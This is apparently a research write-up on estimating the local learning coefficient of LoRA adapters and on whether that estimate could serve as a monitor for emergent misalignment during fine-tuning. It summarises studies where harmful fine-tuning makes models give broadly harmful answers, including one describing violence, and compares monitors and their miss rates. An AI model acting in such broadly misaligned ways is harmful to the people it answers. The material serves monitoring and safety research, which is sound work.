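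Suppose a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has a scale of 1, entries of about 0.02 in A, and B close to zero. If the loss doesn't constrain the draws, γ = 100 gives each adapter weight a standard deviation of 0.1. The resulting noise in each entry of the adapted matrix is about 0.04, twice the size of a pretrained weight of 0.02. This noise is concentrated in 16 directions with singular values of about 42, while a random matrix with independent entries of size 0.02 has a largest singular value of about 2.6. With γ = 10,000, the noise per entry falls to 0.0009 and its singular values to about 0.9. This noise is small compared with the pretrained matrix but could still hide a learned update whose singular values are near 1.

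For each saved displacement u, one Hessian-vector product gives the curvature term ½uᵀFu, which can be compared with the actual KL loss. If the averages agree, the loss is nearly quadratic where the draws lie, and a converged estimate is the soft rank. The comparison should use the same data as the estimate, because the number of model outputs limits the number of curved directions.

A gap between the two averages needs more careful interpretation for an adapter than for a component of Pythia-1B. When the update doesn't use all its ranks, the theory predicts a contribution that curvature doesn't capture, so the gap can be a real part of the LLC if the draws still preserve the model's predictions. Otherwise, the gap probably means only that the draws have moved too far.

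**A run with the loss term removed.** Repeat the chain with the same starting point, step size, pull and random noise, but without the loss gradient. Then compute τ times the average rise in loss as usual. On a quadratic loss, a long run of this kind gives (τ/2γ) Σ μᵢ. For the loss from the first section with curvatures 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, the results are:

| τ/γ | With the loss term | Without the loss term |
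|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 50.5 |

In the first row, the loss has almost no effect on the draws, and the estimate measures total curvature. In the second row, the loss clearly constrains the draws, but the two flattest directions are still nearly unconstrained at τ/γ = 100. A large difference therefore doesn't show that the sampler has counted every direction.

The checks are most useful in combination:

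| KL to the draws | Effect of removing the loss term | Actual loss compared with curvature | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Any | Any | Response to a large disturbance |
| Small | Little or none | Close | Total curvature |
| Small | Large | Close | Soft rank at the chosen γ/τ |
| Small | Large | Clearly higher | Possibly a contribution from unused ranks |

For the last case, a further test is to halve the displacements of the saved draws and recompute the loss. A quadratic loss falls to a quarter of its value and a quartic loss to a sixteenth. The test should use the KL loss, because at a checkpoint where training has not converged, the slope of the cross-entropy loss would add a term that falls only by half.

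## Comparing estimates across checkpoints of a fine-tuning run

A curve of LLC estimates over a fine-tuning run is harder to interpret than one estimate at the end. Mid-run, the loss is still falling, so the checkpoint isn't at a minimum and the gradient there changes the estimate. The adapter's shape, the loss and the learning rate also change between checkpoints, and each can change the estimate even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

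Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with about three million parameters. They used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages, most of which coincided with recognizable changes in the model. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then learned longer common sequences, and then formed induction heads. The estimates were stable when localization was strong enough. However, the researchers call it "an interesting open problem" to explain why the estimates should make sense away from a minimum.

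### What a slope does to the estimate

The results given earlier for a linear loss come from a short calculation by Cai. Near the checkpoint, let the loss be L(w*) + g·x, where x is the displacement and g is the gradient. Let h be the standard deviation that the Gaussian pull alone allows, so that h² = 1/γ. The localized posterior is then

p(x) ∝ exp( −τ g·x − ‖x‖²/(2h²) )

Completing the square turns the exponent into −‖x + τh²g‖²/(2h²) plus a constant. The draws therefore follow a Gaussian centred at −τh²g, with standard deviation h in every direction. The slope moves them downhill without changing their spread. Their loss gap has mean −τh²‖g‖² and variance h²‖g‖². The standard estimator multiplies the mean by τ, and the heat-capacity estimator multiplies the variance by τ², which gives

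- mean-based estimate: −τ²h²‖g‖²
- variance-based estimate: +τ²h²‖g‖²

With τ = 100, h = 0.01 and a gradient of length 2, the draws are centred 0.02 downhill from the checkpoint, where the loss is 0.04 lower. The two estimates are −4 and +4, although the loss has no curvature.

A negative estimate therefore shows that w* isn't a minimum, as *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out. But w* may not be a minimum even when the estimate is positive, because the slope may have cancelled only part of the curvature's contribution.

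The slope can also produce false peaks. If the gradient norm at one checkpoint is three times that at its neighbours, the variance-based estimate in this example jumps from 4 to 36 and then returns to 4, which looks like a brief phase transition on a plot. The mean-based estimate falls to −36 at the same checkpoint.

Real losses also curve, which reduces the effect. For a direction with curvature μ and slope g, write c = τμ/(τμ + γ), which is 0 in a flat direction and close to 1 in a steep one. Cai's general formulas then reduce to

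- mean-based estimate: c/2 − τ²h²g² (1 − c)(1 − c/2)
- variance-based estimate: c²/2 + τ²h²g² (1 − c)³

The first term in each line is the contribution of curvature, and the second is the error from the slope. If the slope would contribute 4 in a flat direction, the errors are:

| Curvature compared with γ/τ | c | Error in the mean-based estimate | Error in the variance-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
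| Zero | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Equal | 0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Nine times as large | 0.9 | −0.22 | +0.004 |

The variance-based estimate is much less sensitive to slopes in directions the data constrain tightly. Neither estimator has an advantage in flat directions.

Strong localization doesn't solve the problem. When the pull dominates in every direction, the mean-based estimate is approximately

h² ( ½ τ Σμᵢ − τ²‖g‖² )

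Reducing h shrinks the slope and curvature terms by the same factor. For example, if the gradient has length 2 and the curvatures sum to 1,000, the estimate is negative whenever τ exceeds 125, however small h is. So estimates can be stable under strong localization, as Hoogland and colleagues found, and still have a large error from the slope. A lower τ reduces this error relative to the curvature term but raises the curvature threshold.

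The simplest remedy is to use the KL loss, as Ji and colleagues did, because g is then zero at every checkpoint. For questions about the training loss itself, the main alternative is the variance-based estimator, which needs a correction for minibatch noise.

### A variance estimator that corrects for minibatch noise

The variance-based estimator multiplies the variance of the minibatch noise by τ². Cai's Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE) measures the noise and subtracts it:

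1. Run a localized SGLD chain from the checkpoint. Decide beforehand which states to keep, such as the last 70 percent.
2. At each kept state m, draw N new minibatches, independent of those used for the gradients, and compute the loss on each.
3. Compute the average L̄ₘ and the sample variance sₘ² of these N losses. The weights are the same for all N, so sₘ² measures only noise.
4. Compute the variance of L̄ₘ across the kept states. It includes both the real variation in the loss and the noise that remains after averaging.
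5. Subtract the average of sₘ²/N and multiply the result by τ².

In one line,

SIVE = τ² [ Varₘ(L̄ₘ) − averageₘ(sₘ²/N) ]

Cai proves that this is an unbiased estimate of τ² times the variance of the noiseless loss over the states the chain visited. The proof doesn't require the chain to have converged, so it doesn't guarantee that those states represent the localized posterior. SIVE also doesn't correct errors from large steps or noisy gradients. Replacing negative estimates with zero would introduce an upward bias.

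In a test on the loss u², whose true λ is 1/2, the correction removed most of the error. With τ = 10,000, N = 64 and noise of standard deviation 0.002, the noise adds 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the estimate. The uncorrected estimator returned 6.83, while SIVE returned 0.58, close to the 0.55 that Cai calculated for the step size used.

Cai then trained five small classifiers on MNIST for 100 epochs and ran five chains at each checkpoint. The table gives averages over the five training runs. The three mean-based columns use the same draws but subtract different reference losses.

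| Epoch | Training loss | Mean-based, checkpoint's loss | Mean-based, lowest loss in the chain | Mean-based, lowest loss at the final checkpoint | Uncorrected variance | SIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

In every run, SIVE fell by 86 to 88 percent, reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, and then rose by 28.5 to 39.4 percent. The uncorrected variance continued to fall between epochs 40 and 100 because its noise component fell by 290 while SIVE rose by 48. Noise made up 55.1 percent of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5 percent at epoch 40 and 59.2 percent at epoch 100. The early drop and late rise reported earlier for 19 of 20 combinations of run and scale are based on epochs 1, 40 and 100, and the one exception was at the largest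 h.

The meaning of the late rise is less clear. Cai also subtracted the part of each loss that the gradient at the checkpoint predicts, which should reduce the effect of the slope. The rise then remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. This subtraction doesn't cleanly isolate curvature either, because the removed part was strongly correlated with the remainder. Because Cai tied h to the typical size of the weights, the scale of the measurement also changed as the weights grew.

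All the neural-network results come from one MNIST architecture, and Cai didn't test SIVE on adapters or language models. The amount of computation would be a serious obstacle there. Cai computed losses on 512 minibatches of 64 examples at each of 100,000 steps, or about 3.3 billion single-example losses per chain. The method needs these losses only at the states it keeps, so one could reduce the computation by keeping far fewer states. But the heat-capacity estimator would still have a large random error for adapters, so SIVE is more useful as a check on a few checkpoints than as the main estimator for a LoRA run.

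### Changes that can mislead

Removing the slope still leaves several ways for the estimate to change without any change in behaviour.

**Update rank.** Ferry and colleagues show that an adapter's theoretical λ increases with the rank of its update, and the soft rank depends on the update's singular values. The rank doesn't always grow during fine-tuning. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked rank-16 adapters in eight Llama and Qwen models trained on mathematics problems. It measured the effective rank, which is 16 if all the singular values are equal and about 2.1 if one is 1 and the other fifteen are 0.1.

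In supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank began to rise after about 25 steps at learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, but fell at lower and higher rates. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt, the effective rank fell at every rate. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to GRPO's subtraction of the group's average reward.

One control is to run the synthetic low-rank problem from the calibration routine with each checkpoint's factors A and B. If the synthetic estimate changes by the same amount as the real one, the shape of the update is enough to explain the change.

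**Balance between A and B.** *Stable-LoRA* (2026) reports that the norm of B grows rapidly from near zero during training, while the norm of A stays larger and roughly steady. In the one-parameter adapter with τ = γ, if a stays at 1 while b grows from 0.1 to 1, the soft rank rises from 0.251 to 0.333, although the true λ stays at 1/2. Balancing the factors at every checkpoint removes this effect, except near the start of the run.

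A stricter control for both rank and balance is to sample a fresh adapter on each merged checkpoint, using the same random A every time. The sampled factors then start from the same values at each checkpoint, so only the merged network differs. A flat curve from this control isn't conclusive, because a fresh adapter can miss a narrow change.

The mean-based estimate can rise merely because the checkpoint's own loss falls, as in the full-model sweep of Pythia-1B described earlier. In Cai's table, the estimate rose by 121 between epochs 40 and 100 with the checkpoint's own loss as the reference, but fell by 26 with the lowest loss in the chain and by 412 with the reference from the final checkpoint. The KL loss avoids the need to choose a reference. With cross-entropy, one should plot the average loss of the draws and the loss of the checkpoint as separate curves.

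Fine-tuning runs often reduce the learning rate near the end. For example, the LoRA runs in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) kept it at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the first 80 percent of training, then lowered it gradually to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Training noise keeps the loss slightly above its minimum, and with plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, this excess loss is roughly proportional to the learning rate. A tenfold reduction in the rate would therefore lower an excess of 0.01 nats to about 0.001. With cross-entropy and τ = 1,000, this can raise the mean-based estimate by 9 even if the model learns nothing new.

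The best control is to compare only checkpoints from the part of the run with a constant learning rate. If the estimate changes just as the learning rate starts to fall, one can repeat the run with a later reduction. If the change then also occurs later, the schedule probably caused it.

The estimated LLC can also change because the geometry changes while behaviour barely does, and none of these controls would remove that effect. In the grid experiments of *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, the estimated LLC gradually fell during the second half of the final phase in every run, while the agent's policy and regret barely changed. The paper suggests that training was moving towards simpler weights that implement the same policy. The fall may therefore be real, but it isn't evidence of a change in what the agent does. Only separate tests of behaviour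 can show whether behaviour changed along with the estimate.

### A protocol for comparing checkpoints

1. **Fix the loss and inputs.** Use the KL divergence from each checkpoint's own predictions, on the same inputs for every checkpoint and run. Record cross-entropy and behaviour separately.
2. **Fix the settings on a pilot run.** Choose τ, γ, the step size and the chain length using early, middle and late checkpoints, then leave the pilot out of the results. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge earlier. Keep γ in absolute units, because a radius proportional to the size of each matrix would prevent B from moving at the start.
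3. **Run several chains per checkpoint.** Use the same random noise and minibatch order at every checkpoint, which Hoogland and colleagues found made the curve smoother without affecting its overall shape. Repeat a few checkpoints with new noise, since an error common to all of them would otherwise go unnoticed.
4. **Train with several seeds.** In the grid experiments, 25 agents trained with the same settings had an average estimate of 329 in the final phase, with a standard deviation of 85. It's therefore better to compare each run with its own earlier checkpoints than to compare levels between runs.
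5. **Train a harmless baseline.** Match the number and length of examples, the adapter, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, and use the same number of seeds.
6. **Write down the rule for calling a change** before estimating anything on the runs of interest.

The last step matters because a long, noisy curve nearly always has some feature near a known event. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that most evidence for the LLC comes from matching transitions to known events after training, and that nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition.

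Hoogland and colleagues used an automatic rule to mark stage boundaries. They smoothed the curve, computed its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was within a set tolerance of zero. They acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithm and the tolerance. Across five training seeds, the rule gave the same first four stages in the language model, but it split the fifth stage in three of the runs.

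For a LoRA run with few checkpoints, a simpler rule is easier to test. A jump is the absolute change in log λ̂ between neighbouring checkpoints. With three runs on the dataset of interest and three on a harmless dataset, a difference counts only if the largest jump in every run of interest exceeds the largest jump in every harmless run. If the two datasets had no systematic effect on the jumps, all 20 ways of choosing the top three runs out of six would be equally likely, so the rule would give a false alarm 5 percent of the time.

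Monitoring a single new run needs more baselines. If the alarm threshold is the largest jump in three harmless runs, a fourth harmless run has a 1 in 4 chance of exceeding it. Reducing that chance to 5 percent requires 19 harmless runs. Even then, an alarm shows only that the run is unusual compared with the baselines, and an unfamiliar but harmless dataset could also trigger it.

### The cost of an example

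Suppose a fine-tuning run has 1,000 training steps and 20 saved checkpoints, and each checkpoint needs four chains of 2,000 steps. The estimates for this run take 20 × 4 × 2,000 = 160,000 minibatch gradients, 160 times as many as the training. The full protocol, with three runs of interest, three harmless runs and calibration on a pilot, requires:

| Part | Calculation | Minibatch gradients |
|---|---|---|
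| Sweep over step sizes | 5 settings × 3 checkpoints × 4 chains × 2,000 steps | 120,000 |
| Check with chains ten times as long | 3 checkpoints × 4 chains × 20,000 steps | 240,000 |
| Three runs of interest | 3 × 160,000 | 480,000 |
| Three harmless runs | 3 × 160,000 | 480,000 |
| Total | | 1,320,000 |

Training all seven runs, including the pilot, takes only 7,000 gradients. The KL loss and the recording of losses add further forward passes.

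The total is about 370 GPU-hours if each gradient takes one second. It would be more than 11,000 at about 31 seconds per step, the speed implied by Urdshals and colleagues' timing for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 GPU-hours to estimate one curve for their three-million-parameter model, with 20 chains of 200 steps per checkpoint. They used fewer chains for additional training runs, which reduced the compute to about two TPU-hours per run.

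In the example, estimating only every second checkpoint would save 480,000 gradients, but it would locate changes only to within 100 training steps instead of 50. Shortening the chains would save as much, but they might then end before settling along flat directions. Dropping the harmless runs would also save 480,000 gradients, but we could not then tell an unusual jump from an ordinary one.

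## Using the estimate to detect emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a convenient test case for the adapter LLC. In the best-known example, training a language model to write insecure code also makes it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) gave models the start of a sentence about being betrayed by a trusted person. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after fine-tuning on secure code, but about tracking the person down and shooting them after fine-tuning on insecure code.

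According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for emergent misalignment, a single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce it. On a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 entries, few enough to run long chains and compute the full curvature matrix. Experimenters also know which training data are harmful, can pair them with harmless answers to the same questions, and can test the model's behaviour at every checkpoint.

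No published study appears to have estimated the LLC over a fine-tuning run that produced emergent misalignment. The evidence on whether the LLC would show a signal is indirect, and some of it suggests that it would not.

### How abrupt the change is

A jump in the LLC is more likely if the model itself changes suddenly. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a rank-1 adapter passed through a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B by training it alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They used two designs:

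| | Rank-1 design | Rank-32 design |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | One | On all target matrices |
| α | 256 | 64 |
| Scale α/r | 256 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

At regular intervals, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Both designs produced emergent misalignment.

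The internal signs of a transition were less consistent. To find sudden turns in the adapter's path through weight space, Rao and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its displacements from the current step to five steps earlier and to five steps later. This similarity is −1 on a straight path and +1 at a complete reversal. In the rank-1 design, it spiked at about step 200 of the first phase but not in later phases. The gradient norm in the rank-32 design also had an isolated spike at about step 200. Rao and colleagues found no match between these signals and the misalignment rate, but the evidence from the turn is weak because they compared a turn in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from the rank-32 design.

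Rao and colleagues also found an artefact of answer length that would affect an LLC study. 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and more harmful training didn't bring it back, but the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. Once the lengths matched, harmful training could misalign the model again. An LLC comparison between harmful and harmless runs also needs matched answer lengths. It needs to absorb the scale α/r as well, because for the same A and B, the curvature in adapter weights is 16,384 times as large at a scale of 256 as at a scale of 2.

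Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 adapters and compared each model with a version trained on secure code. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the difference in alignment stayed near zero until step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding task, and then grew sharply. Models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned much earlier, at about 39 percent progress on average. The code runs are better suited to LLC estimation because the loss has probably flattened by the time behaviour changes. In the medical runs, a loss that is still sloping could produce a false peak in the estimate.

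Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an analysis by Arnold and Lörch, which found that alignment accounted for only about 3 percent of the total change in behaviour and degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. An LLC jump during such a run could easily come from changes in behaviour other than alignment.

Other evidence suggests a gradual change. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, evaluated Qwen2.5-7B at every checkpoint. In medical fine-tuning, hallucination rose about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour did. In mathematics fine-tuning, hallucination also rose but no malicious behaviour followed, so a rise in hallucination isn't specific to misalignment.

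The usual measure, the share of answers scoring below a threshold, can also make a gradual change look sudden. If the judge's alignment scores have a standard deviation of 15 and their mean falls steadily from 90 to 75, 60, 45 and 30, the share of answers below 30 is about 0.003, 0.1, 2, 16 and 50 percent. A plot of this share shows a sharp transition even though the mean falls in a straight line. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the share changes substantially with the judge or threshold applied to the same answers, and that it doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability.

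### What the shape of the adapter suggests

A comparison of optimizers shows the link between adapters and misalignment most clearly. In a 2026 forum post about work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, Jason reports a sweep over four sizes of Qwen3, four optimizers, four harmful datasets and two batch sizes. Misalignment rates differed sevenfold between optimizers. Muon preserved alignment best and Lion worst, and the differences remained at equal training loss.

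Adam and Lion concentrated the update in a few singular directions, while Muon spread it almost evenly. Adding a penalty that favoured a flatter spectrum restored much of the alignment for Adam and Lion while barely raising the training loss. With Adam, it removed all the misalignment caused by insecure code. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that concentrated updates contribute to misalignment, but plain SGD doesn't fit the pattern. SGD produced the most concentrated updates, yet its models were better aligned, and the penalty made them less aligned. The SGD runs also had much higher training losses, which makes them hard to compare with the others.

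An adapter LLC would probably respond to these differences in spectrum. In the earlier 768-by-768 example with r = 8 and γ/τ = 10⁻⁴, suppose the squared singular values of the update add up to 0.0008. The soft rank is 4,592 if all eight are equal and about 3,410 if one singular value accounts for the whole update. The estimate would then be lower for the more misaligned model, but a singular value decomposition of the same adapter gives this information in seconds. The estimate would also give the wrong order for SGD.

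The nominal rank affects misalignment too. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. The loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank increased, but misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50. Cundy's explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the specific skill and instead amplifies a persona the model already has, while a very small adapter can't learn much.

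The results are noisy. Only about 2 percent of answers were misaligned, most of the effect came from two questions, and ranks above 192 used a base model compressed to four bits. If the peak is real, the level of the adapter LLC can't measure misalignment across ranks, because misalignment rises and then falls with rank while the theoretical LLC keeps rising. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with every rank in use and every change detectable, the theoretical value is λ = 8,190 at rank 2, 195,456 at rank 48 and 1,966,080 at rank 512.

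### Narrow and general solutions

A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice without becoming harmful elsewhere. If this narrow solution and the broadly misaligned one occupy regions of different volume, their LLCs should differ.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues' finding that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, based on measures of efficiency and stability. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) similarly describes the general solution as more stable and lower in loss. Soligo and colleagues tested stability by adding noise to all the adapter's weights at once, which degraded the narrow solution more.

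This noise test is the closest existing evidence to an LLC measurement, because the LLC estimator also adds noise and records the loss. But adding equal noise to every weight measures total curvature, which can rank two solutions differently from the LLC. Suppose a narrow adapter has 10 directions of curvature 1, and a general adapter has 30 directions of curvature 0.1. Equal noise raises the narrow adapter's loss more than three times as much as the general adapter's, even though the narrow adapter has the lower LLC (5, compared with 15). Repeating the test with a sampler constrained by the loss, at several values of γ/τ, would show whether the LLC ranks the tested solutions in the same order.

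The narrow solution may not be a minimum. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raise and lower the rate. They found no run with notably better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. If ordinary training would move a narrow adapter towards the general solution, the slope of the loss at the narrow adapter would add an error to the estimate there. The KL loss would remove that error but measure the adapter's current predictions instead of how well it performs the harmful task.

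If the general solution is simpler and more accurate, it has the lower free energy at every large sample size, and the posterior never switches from narrow to general. Training could still reach the narrow solution first, as the insecure-code runs of Schreiber and Goldstein suggest. The LLC should then fall when broad misalignment begins, but the soft rank rises as the update grows, so the two effects could cancel.

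### Cheaper signals

An LLC estimate should be compared with the training loss and gradient norm, which are already available during training and require no extra computation. Zhang and colleagues found that, in most cases, misalignment increased roughly with the logarithm of the fall in training loss. This makes the loss a strong baseline within one kind of run, but a poor guide across datasets, because it also falls when a model learns something harmless.

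Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared several signals directly in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Their own monitor uses seven directions in a model's activations, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To find each direction, they gave the original model system prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait and took the difference between the average activations. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction.

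They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with rank-16 adapters. For each signal, they used four datasets to fit a regression that predicts the misalignment rate, then tested it on three others. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned, and 217 of the 468 test checkpoints exceeded this threshold.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
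|---|---|---|
| Total size of the LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the average activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the LoRA update in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The last result depends on using a random forest, since a linear regression on the same seven directions missed 16.6 percent and flagged 21.1 percent. The monitor also gave little advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, four triggered an alarm before crossing the behavioural threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards.

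The monitor distinguished harmful training from harmless training on the same questions. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models on paired safe and dangerous answers about extreme sports, it missed 6.2 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9 percent of the safe ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, safe training moved the activations 72 percent as far as dangerous training, so distance alone would have distinguished the two poorly. The monitor's main weakness is that it needs labelled examples from similar runs. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4 percent afterwards. It also failed when training started from an already misaligned model.

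Two other methods use the weights directly. *Watch the Weights* (2025) extracts the top singular vectors of the difference between fine-tuned and base weights, then monitors activity along those directions. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method by Fierro and Roger that detects emergent misalignment during training from the cosine similarity between the weight update and a known misalignment direction. The evidence for that method is limited to 7-billion-parameter models.

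*Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) proposes a way to measure degeneracy with less compute, using the spectra of a layer's activations and gradients. The fastest version takes one forward pass and a singular value decomposition, compared with 4,400 forward and backward passes for each of the paper's LLC estimates. The method was tested only on small models. The results also show why simple baselines matter. Across 14 reduced-rank regression problems, calibrated LLC estimates had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true λ, while the bottleneck width multiplied by the true rank had a correlation of 0.99.

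Sampling the model's answers is the most direct way to detect misalignment, and it takes less compute than estimating the LLC. Sampling 400 answers of 200 tokens produces 80,000 tokens. Four chains of 2,000 steps, with minibatches of eight texts of 500 tokens, process 32 million tokens, and each step also needs a backward pass. If the true rate of misaligned answers is 2 percent, an estimate from 400 answers has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of answers would halve that error and still take a small fraction of the compute of an LLC estimate.

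### What the LLC would have to add

An LLC estimate would be worth the computation if it changed before behaviour did, or if it revealed a problem that the test questions missed, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Merely matching the result of a behavioural test at the same checkpoint would not be enough. The estimate also needs no labelled examples of misalignment, so an alarm threshold based on harmless runs might work for models and datasets on which the trait monitor fails, although nobody has tested this.

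The LLC also has to provide information beyond the loss, the size of the update and its singular values. Otherwise, a calculation that needs less compute would give the same warning.

### An experiment that could settle it

The experiment has two parts. The first would test whether the LLC can distinguish checkpoints that have learned the same task equally well but differ in broad misalignment. The optimizer results make this test possible. Experimenters would train rank-32 adapters on a Qwen3 model with Muon, Adam and Lion, and compare checkpoints at equal training loss.

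Advice datasets are a more reliable choice than insecure code for inducing emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from code in only two of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters, but misalignment from medical advice in all 12. Jason reports no systematic effect of model size above one billion parameters, so the code results may not depend on size alone.

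1. Choose two harmful advice datasets and write harmless answers of the same length to the same questions.
2. Train three seeds with each optimizer on all four datasets, for a total of 36 runs. Save one checkpoint from each run, at a training loss fixed in advance for each dataset.
3. Merge each adapter into the base model and estimate the LLC with a fresh adapter, using the KL loss on the same texts throughout. Repeat with five random draws of A, the same five for every checkpoint.
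4. Measure misalignment with several hundred answers and two judges. Record the average score, coherence and capability as well as the misalignment rate.

Using a fresh adapter keeps the trained adapter's singular values from directly entering the estimate. If the general solution is more degenerate, the average LLC on harmful data should be highest for Muon, lower for Adam and lowest for Lion. If every order were equally likely, this order would appear in both harmful datasets 1 time in 36. It should be absent from the harmless runs, because if it appeared there too, the optimizer could be affecting the LLC without affecting alignment. Within each optimizer, the more misaligned seeds should also have lower estimates.

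This part needs 180 estimates, which would take 400 GPU-hours at 8,000 minibatch gradients per estimate and one second per gradient. If the LLC can't separate these checkpoints, there is little reason to go on to the second part.

The second part tests whether the estimate can give early warning, using the rank-1 design on Qwen2.5-14B. At rank 1 the update has only one singular value, so its rank can't grow during training and its spectrum is just its size. The experimenters would train 12 models on risky financial advice and 19 on safe answers of matching length, with 20 checkpoints each. They would balance the trained adapter's factors before sampling it. As in the earlier protocol, the largest jump in log λ̂ among the 19 harmless runs sets the alarm threshold, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

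Behavioural onset is the first of two consecutive checkpoints with more than 6 percent misaligned answers. With 720 answers per checkpoint, the standard error at that rate is 0.9 percentage points. If each alarm were equally likely to come before or after onset, the chance of at least 10 of the 12 alarms coming before it would be 2 percent. Ties and missed alarms count as failures.

The training loss, gradient norm, update size and trait monitor should go through the same procedure, with thresholds set from the same harmless runs. This comparison matters because harmful data can be unusual in ways unrelated to broad misalignment. Rao and colleagues, for example, found higher gradient norms during harmful training than during safe training. An LLC alarm that comes no earlier than a gradient-norm alarm would add nothing. The estimates for this part would take about 1,400 GPU-hours at one second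 per gradient, not counting calibration.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The optimizers have the same LLC order on harmless data | The LLC reflects the optimizer |
| The LLC predicts misalignment only until the singular values are included | The update spectrum is a cheaper source of the same information |
| The LLC separates misaligned checkpoints but gives no early alarm | It describes the solution but can't warn of it |
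| The LLC separates them, and its alarm precedes both behaviour and the cheaper signals | It is useful for monitoring this kind of run |
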